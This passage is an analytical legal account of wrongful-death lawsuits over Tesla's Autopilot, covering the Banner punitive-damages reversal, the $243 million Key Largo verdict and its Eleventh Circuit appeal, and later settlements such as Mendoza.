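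Tesla said it had been open about this limitation. It also said that after the 2016 crash it had changed the system to rely more on radar to detect obstacles, because the cameras had failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Both statements can be true, since improving sensing in general does not necessarily make a car respond to a truck crossing its path.

But Musk had described the radar change in much stronger terms. In September 2016 he said Tesla was confident that the car would detect anything large, metallic or dense by radar and start braking, and that the object "could be a truck crossing the road". He thought a car with Autosteer on would most likely come to a complete stop. Banner's car had Autosteer on and did not brake. This may be the hardest of Musk's statements about Autopilot for Tesla to explain, because it concerned the same hazard that had killed Brown four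 months earlier.

A Florida judge had excused Musk from questioning in the Banner case in 2022, so the family relied on employees to describe his role. Christopher Moore, a former director of Autopilot software, called Musk "hands-on" and "very involved with making certain decisions around how things should work".

The family's expert, Mary "Missy" Cummings, a Duke University professor who had advised NHTSA, wrote that Tesla was guilty of "intentional misconduct and gross negligence" because it had not tested and improved Autopilot between the two crashes. She counted as many as twenty ways the company had caused Banner's death. But gross negligence is a legal question, and her opinion added little to the engineers' testimony on what Tesla knew. In the Key Largo case, she acknowledged that she had no scientific study or empirical data to support her view that the name Autopilot confused users.

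### Judge Scott allows a punitive claim

In Florida, a plaintiff may claim punitive damages only after showing the judge evidence that provides a reasonable basis for them. At trial, the plaintiff must then prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. The state's punitive-damages statute defines intentional misconduct as going ahead despite actually knowing that the conduct is wrong and that injury is highly probable. It defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for the life or safety of others.

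Banner's widow, Kim Banner, sought to add a claim for punitive damages in August 2023. Her lawyers argued that Tesla had left a known defect in place and misled the public to gain market share and avoid bankruptcy.

Judge Reid Scott of the Palm Beach County circuit court allowed the claim on 17 November 2023, seventeen days after the Molander verdict. He also refused to dismiss the lawsuit without a trial. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit blaming Tesla's Autopilot for driver's death can go to trial* (2023), he had ordered the rulings sealed, but they appeared by mistake on the court clerk's website, where a reporter retrieved the 23-page decision.

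Scott based the punitive claim on three aspects of Tesla's conduct, which Kuntz later summarised in the appeals ruling:

- Tesla knew of the risk of accidents with cross traffic but did not modify the technology, did not adequately warn that the system could not detect such traffic, and misrepresented it in advertising.
- It let drivers engage Autopilot on roads other than limited-access highways without cross traffic.
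- It monitored attention through steering-wheel torque instead of a camera.

Scott called Banner's crash "eerily similar" to Brown's. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023), he wrote that one could reasonably conclude that Tesla, through Musk and its engineers, was "acutely aware" of Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic. He noted that nothing in the 2016 video indicated that it was "aspirational", and he found its scenarios "not dissimilar" to what Banner had faced. He was sure it would leave some ordinary consumers believing a Tesla could drive itself hands-free. He also thought a jury should hear the argument that the warnings in Tesla's manual and on-screen agreement were inadequate.

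Scott had to decide only whether the evidence gave a jury a reasonable basis for concluding that Tesla had known of a defect, though some press coverage treated his order as a finding that it had. Tesla could still have contested all of the evidence at trial. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith nonetheless thought the judge's summary of the evidence pointed to "alarming inconsistencies" between what Tesla knew internally and its marketing.

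### The Fourth District reverses

Tesla appealed before trial. On 26 February 2025, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Scott's decision to allow the claim for punitive damages. Judge Kuntz wrote the opinion.

The court relied on a 1986 Florida Supreme Court case, *Chrysler v. Wolmer*. A woman had died when another vehicle hit her car from behind and the car's fuel tank exploded, and a jury had awarded $3 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the award, holding that punitive damages for negligence require the same degree of fault as a manslaughter conviction and that even ordinary gross negligence is not enough. The legislature rewrote the punitive-damages statute in 1999, but Kuntz pointed out that the Supreme Court had reaffirmed the manslaughter comparison in 2016.

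The court used the instruction that Florida judges give juries in manslaughter trials, which requires that a defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that its conduct was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". The judges found nothing in the record to support such a finding against Tesla. They wrote that the evidence indicated that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse, as was industry practice. They added that Tesla could not be liable for leaving out technology that "did not exist" and that it had never advertised.

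The opinion describes the warnings at length. Tesla warned drivers in the manual that Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was not a collision avoidance system and could not detect all objects, especially above 50 mph. Before using Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message saying that Tesla had designed it for highways with a centre divider and "no cross-traffic". Each time he switched it on, the display showed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel.

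Tesla had also argued that Banner was unlikely to misunderstand any of this. He was a software engineer who repaired and rebuilt his own vehicles. He had bought Enhanced Autopilot but declined the Full Self-Driving option, which promised more automation once Tesla made it available. The court mentioned these facts when summarizing Tesla's case but did not discuss them in its analysis. They suggest that Banner knew he had not bought a self-driving car, but they are much weaker evidence about whether he expected Autopilot to brake for a truck.

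### Where the courts parted

Much of the disagreement is about the word "likely". Payne's testimony and Brown's death are good evidence that Tesla knew Autopilot could miss a crossing truck, but they don't by themselves show that Tesla knew the system was likely to kill. A fatal collision with a truck that the driver also failed to notice was very improbable on any single trip, but another such death was much easier to foresee over many cars and several years. The Fourth District did not say whether it meant the risk on a single trip or the risk across all those cars and years. But its standard, borrowed from manslaughter and from a case that rejected punitive damages over an exploding fuel tank, is hard to reconcile with the broader reading.

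Scott left the adequacy of the warnings to the jury, while the Fourth District took them as evidence that Tesla had not disregarded its customers' safety. The message about cross traffic supports both views, since it warned Banner against using Autosteer on a road like US 441 and also confirms that Tesla knew such roads were a problem. Musk's remark that drivers ignore warnings is a reason to give them less weight. So is Judge Bloom's view of similar display messages in the Key Largo case. Florida law expects a warning to mention the danger of ignoring it, such as serious injury or death, and she considered messages that did not do so closer to instructions. The manual, however, did mention those dangers.

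The Fourth District's reasoning is most convincing on the detection of crossing traffic. NHTSA had found the same limitation in other carmakers' emergency braking, and it would be harsh to punish Tesla for a shortcoming its competitors shared. The reasoning is less convincing on Scott's point about road restrictions. Keeping Autosteer off roads with cross traffic would have required the software to identify the type of road, not to recognise a truck. The 2019 Model S in the Key Largo crash already limited cruise control to 45 mph away from highways, and the plaintiffs' expert in that case, Alan Moore, concluded that Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot by road.

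The appeals court also did not discuss the engineers' testimony or the 2016 video. Its statement that Tesla had not advertised the missing technology is hard to reconcile with Musk's remark about a truck crossing the road. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that led Tesla's appeal, described the marketing at issue as "aspirational statements" that have since proven true. The court did not adopt that argument, and a prediction that later came true would not have helped a driver who relied on it in 2019.

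Four months after the reversal, Bloom declined to follow it and let the Key Largo plaintiffs seek punitive damages. She reasoned that the Fourth District had ruled at the pleading stage, on a less developed record, and appeared to have had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers could avoid it, or that Tesla could fix it. Her distinction is only partly persuasive. The Banner family had already questioned Tesla's engineers under oath and filed excerpts of their testimony, so the case did include evidence of Tesla's knowledge, though the Fourth District did not discuss it. The judges seem to have differed at least as much over how demanding Florida's standard is as over the facts.

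### The Banner settlement

The Fourth District's reversal applied only to the request to add punitive damages, so the claims for strict liability and negligence survived. A jury could still have found the Model 3 defective or Tesla's warnings inadequate, and awarded compensation, without finding that anyone's conduct was comparable to manslaughter. Tesla could have answered that Banner was speeding with his hands off the wheel and that the truck driver had failed to yield. The trucking company had already settled confidentially with Kim Banner.

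The ruling removed the greatest financial risk. *Tesla Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Continues in Death of Jeremy Banner* compared the case with one against Ford, in which a jury awarded $2.5 billion in punitive damages over a truck roof that collapsed in a rollover.

Tesla settled even though that risk was gone. A court filing of 7 July 2025 disclosed the agreement but not the amount, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla declined to comment. The family's lawyer, Trey Lytal, said he could not discuss the sum, but that the lawsuits against Tesla had "made a big difference". The Key Largo case went to trial in Miami the following week, still including a claim for punitive damages.

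## The $243 million Florida verdict, its appeal and later settlements, 2025–2026

On 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder of Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, when George McGee's Model S hit the Tahoe and drove it into them. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured. Her estate sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. The federal court in Miami combined the cases under Judge Beth Bloom, and in August 2025 a jury awarded the plaintiffs $243 million. Insurance Journal reported that this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

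### Card Sound Road

McGee was driving with Autopilot on, a few miles from home, on a mostly unlit two-lane road where people often walked and parked. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and struck the Tahoe. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. He later acknowledged that anyone watching the road could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds of driving at his speed.

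Pressing the accelerator overrode the speed limit but did not switch Autopilot off. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the pedal is pressed up to 20 percent, that McGee never pressed it further, and that the car kept steering. Tesla maintained that pressing the accelerator also overrides the car's braking, but the plaintiffs disputed that McGee had disabled either the cruise control's braking or the separate automatic emergency brakes.

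The car's data helped both sides. About 66 seconds before impact, the display showed McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm. Its collision warning and emergency brakes could work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with no recorded reason. These details come from the pre-trial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in which Bloom also noted that the plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

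### Twenty-three strikeouts

The plaintiffs had better evidence on how Tesla monitored its drivers. In the three months McGee owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing on Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have brought another strikeout. Tesla's system recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

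Missy Cummings, who had also been an expert for the Banner family, thought the changes in Tesla's later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because they would have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. But she conceded it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

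McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but that he also believed it would stop for a parked car while on Autopilot. These beliefs are compatible, because a driver can know he is responsible and still expect the car to catch his mistakes. The NTSB had found this kind of overreliance in Joshua Brown's crash, three years before McGee's.

### The missing crash data

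Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The plaintiffs presented this to the jury as a cover-up.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called that story false and a "sideshow". It pointed out that before trial Bloom had rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice. It also said that she had come to regard the evidence as irrelevant to punitive damages.

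In October 2025, two months after the verdict, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data, Electrek reported. The sanction makes it harder for Tesla to claim that the plaintiffs' lawyers invented the issue. It does not settle whether the jury should have heard about Tesla's handling of the data, because a company can mishandle evidence after a crash without having designed a defective car.

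### What the jury had to decide

Of the plaintiffs' four claims, Bloom dismissed manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial and let design defect and failure to warn go to the jury, according to the case-summary site Midpage. The 2023 Molander jury in California had considered only a manufacturing defect, so the jurors in the Key Largo case had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective, which the earlier verdict had left open.

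An obvious weakness of the misrepresentation claim was that there was no evidence McGee had seen Tesla's 2016 video or heard any of Musk's statements, although he had probably watched other videos online or on Tesla's website, including one that showed drivers with their hands off the wheel. McGee also did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car.

On design, the plaintiffs criticised three features:

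- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road, against the manual's advice.
- The system checked for hands on the wheel instead of watching the driver with a camera.
- The emergency brakes responded only to objects in the car's own lane.

Tesla's defence was strongest against the third criticism, since McGee had his foot on the accelerator and the Tahoe was off the road. The other two criticisms do not depend on whether the car should have braked. If Autosteer had been unavailable on that road, or if Tesla had locked McGee out after repeated strikeouts, he would have had to steer himself. He might still have reached for the phone, but he would have had more reason to watch the road.

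Tesla argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and said that tests of that year's most advanced vehicles confirmed this. It added that the plaintiffs' experts had not named a comparable car with all the features they wanted, though this does not rule out a car with some of them.

### How the award adds up

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant. Tesla must pay $19,470,000 to the estate and $23,100,000 to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to split, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*.

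The jury found losses of $59 million for the estate and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million. Tesla's share was 33 percent, or $42.57 million. Tesla also owes $200 million in punitive damages, which are not reduced in proportion to its share, bringing the total it owes to $242.57 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused.

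The division of fault also limits how much the verdict helps other families, because most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states, a driver 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing. The estate and Angulo could recover because they had done nothing wrong, and they could not have seen any warning on McGee's display.

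### Three times what?

Florida caps punitive damages at three times "the amount of compensatory damages awarded to each claimant". The law makes an exception for certain dangerous conduct that a defendant knowingly engaged in purely for unreasonable financial gain, but Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm that supports Tesla in the appeal, says the plaintiffs gave up that argument at a hearing. The dispute is over which compensatory figure to multiply:

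- **Tesla's share:** 3 × $42.57 million = $127.71 million. The award is $72.29 million over the cap.
- **The full loss:** 3 × $129 million = $387 million. The award is well under the cap.

Tesla argues for the first figure and the plaintiffs for the second. Bloom used the full $129 million, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla.

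The Chamber relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco*, a 2023 decision of the Florida Supreme Court. The jury had set compensation at $300,000, found the defendant half responsible and added $16 million in punitive damages. The court compared the $16 million with the "net" award of $150,000. This choice made little practical difference, since $16 million was more than fifty times even the full $300,000, but the state's highest court did use the net figure, as Tesla wants.

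The Chamber also gives the example of a defendant only 1 percent at fault for a $1 million loss, who under Bloom's approach would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Her approach can be defended on the ground that a percentage of fault divides the duty to pay without reducing the injuries. The objection to it still looks like Tesla's strongest argument, because an appeals court could accept it without reweighing the evidence about Autopilot.

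### Tesla's motion and Bloom's refusal

On 29 August 2025 Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", and that McGee alone had caused the crash. Against the failure-to-warn claim, it argued that he had neither read nor followed the warnings it gave him. It also argued that if the evidence was insufficient for just one of the theories put to the jury, the whole verdict had to be overturned. If that argument is right, the verdict could be overturned because of the plaintiffs' weakest theory, about braking, even if their others are sound.

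Tesla also argued that it should get a new trial because the plaintiffs' lawyers had inflamed the jury by bringing up the missing data, Musk's predictions about future cars, and crashes unlike McGee's. The complaint about Musk has some merit, since McGee did not say that Musk's remarks had shaped his driving. But a jury deciding whether a design is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect may reasonably consider what Tesla's chief executive had told consumers to expect.

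Tesla noted that the jury had put Angulo's damages at $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. It proposed cutting the total compensatory damages from $129 million to $69 million, which would reduce Tesla's share to about $23 million.

Tesla's main argument against punitive damages relied on the Fourth District's 2025 ruling in the Banner case, which had rejected them on what Tesla called a "materially identical" record. Federal courts applying state law are supposed to reach the same results as state courts would. Bloom had distinguished Banner before trial as a pleading-stage decision. Washington Legal Foundation objects that the Banner family had finished gathering evidence, but the Fourth District was still only reviewing a request to add a claim. The Key Largo jury had heard the whole case and found that the plaintiffs had met Florida's standard.

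In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom denied all of Tesla's requests. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports the jury verdict" and that Tesla's arguments were "virtually the same" as its earlier ones, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $242M Verdict in Florida Autopilot Lawsuit* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). In its opening brief, according to the Chamber, Tesla again disputes the three alleged design defects. It also argues that its warnings made clear that Autopilot would not prevent a crash when the driver was accelerating and the hazard was outside the lane.

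Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The Chamber, joined by insurance, technology and tort-reform associations, called the verdict an "innovation tax". It argued that the plaintiffs wanted extra safeguards only because the car had Autopilot, so Tesla could have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance. It also warned that brakes designed to react to objects outside the lane would sometimes stop the car unnecessarily and cause rear-end collisions.

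The warning about braking describes a real engineering trade-off, but it does not apply to the plaintiffs' other two criticisms. The argument about incentives is less convincing. When a system takes over the steering, the driver may stop watching. An ordinary car does not create that risk, and it is fair to ask the system's maker to manage it.

The Washington Legal Foundation's brief concerns only punitive damages. The foundation argues that Florida law does not allow them when a manufacturer has met industry standards, taken steps to reduce the risk, or bears less blame than someone else. But industry guidance for Level 2 systems leaves supervision to the driver, so meeting it is weak evidence that Tesla did what it should have for a driver whom its system had repeatedly caught not watching.

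The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse or, failing that, to cut punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems had died in a Florida Senate committee in March, Electrek reported, but its sponsor can file it again.

On causation, the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot itself leads people to drive recklessly. The Washington Legal Foundation compares this argument to a failed lawsuit that blamed Apple for distracted driving because its phones tempt people to look at them. The comparison is weak because a phone does not steer the car while its owner looks away. After Bloom's February ruling, Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

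Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation it owes. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that when compensation is substantial, due process may limit punitive damages to an amount "perhaps only equal" to it. Tesla compares the $200 million in punitive damages with the $21,000 civil penalty for a single vehicle that breaks federal safety law. But the maximum penalty for a related series of violations is $105 million, which is the better comparison because Tesla sold the design in many cars.

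The amount at stake varies greatly with how much of Tesla's case the court accepts:

| Possible ruling | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Constitutional limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |
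| Judgment for Tesla | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial. Only the last two rulings in the table would cost Tesla less than the $60 million settlement it turned down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) case record, last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

### Mendoza and other later cases

Since the verdict, Tesla has settled at least two more lawsuits over deaths. The first, in June 2026, concerned a pedestrian killed in Arizona by a car using Full Self-Driving rather than Autopilot.

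The other was Mendoza v. Tesla. At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, was driving a 2014 Model S on Interstate 680 in California with Autopilot engaged. The car was going roughly 70 mph when it hit a fire truck parked across the lanes at the scene of an earlier accident. Mendoza died, and his brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla and Musk had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and that Mendoza had trusted it too much as a result.

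In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but let the fraudulent misrepresentation claims proceed. According to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026), he found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and ruled that the plaintiffs could sue over Musk's public statements, including one that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. "Plausibly" is a low standard, and the plaintiffs would still have had to prove at trial that the name and the statements misled Mendoza, which is hard to do when the driver has died. No jury considered the question because Tesla settled on confidential terms, in a settlement that became known in September 2026.

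Tesla won the Molander trial in 2023. Lambert overlooks that case in writing that Tesla settles its fatal cases just before they reach a jury and lost badly the one time it didn't settle.

The Avila suit in Texas concerns a Model 3 that crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. As in Key Largo, the victim was a bystander, so nobody can reduce the family's damages by blaming her. But in Key Largo, McGee had pressed the pedal by no more than 20 percent, and his car was still steering itself. Tesla therefore has a much stronger argument in Avila that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash. The jury could not hear the NTSB's conclusion, but Tesla could try to prove it from the car's data.
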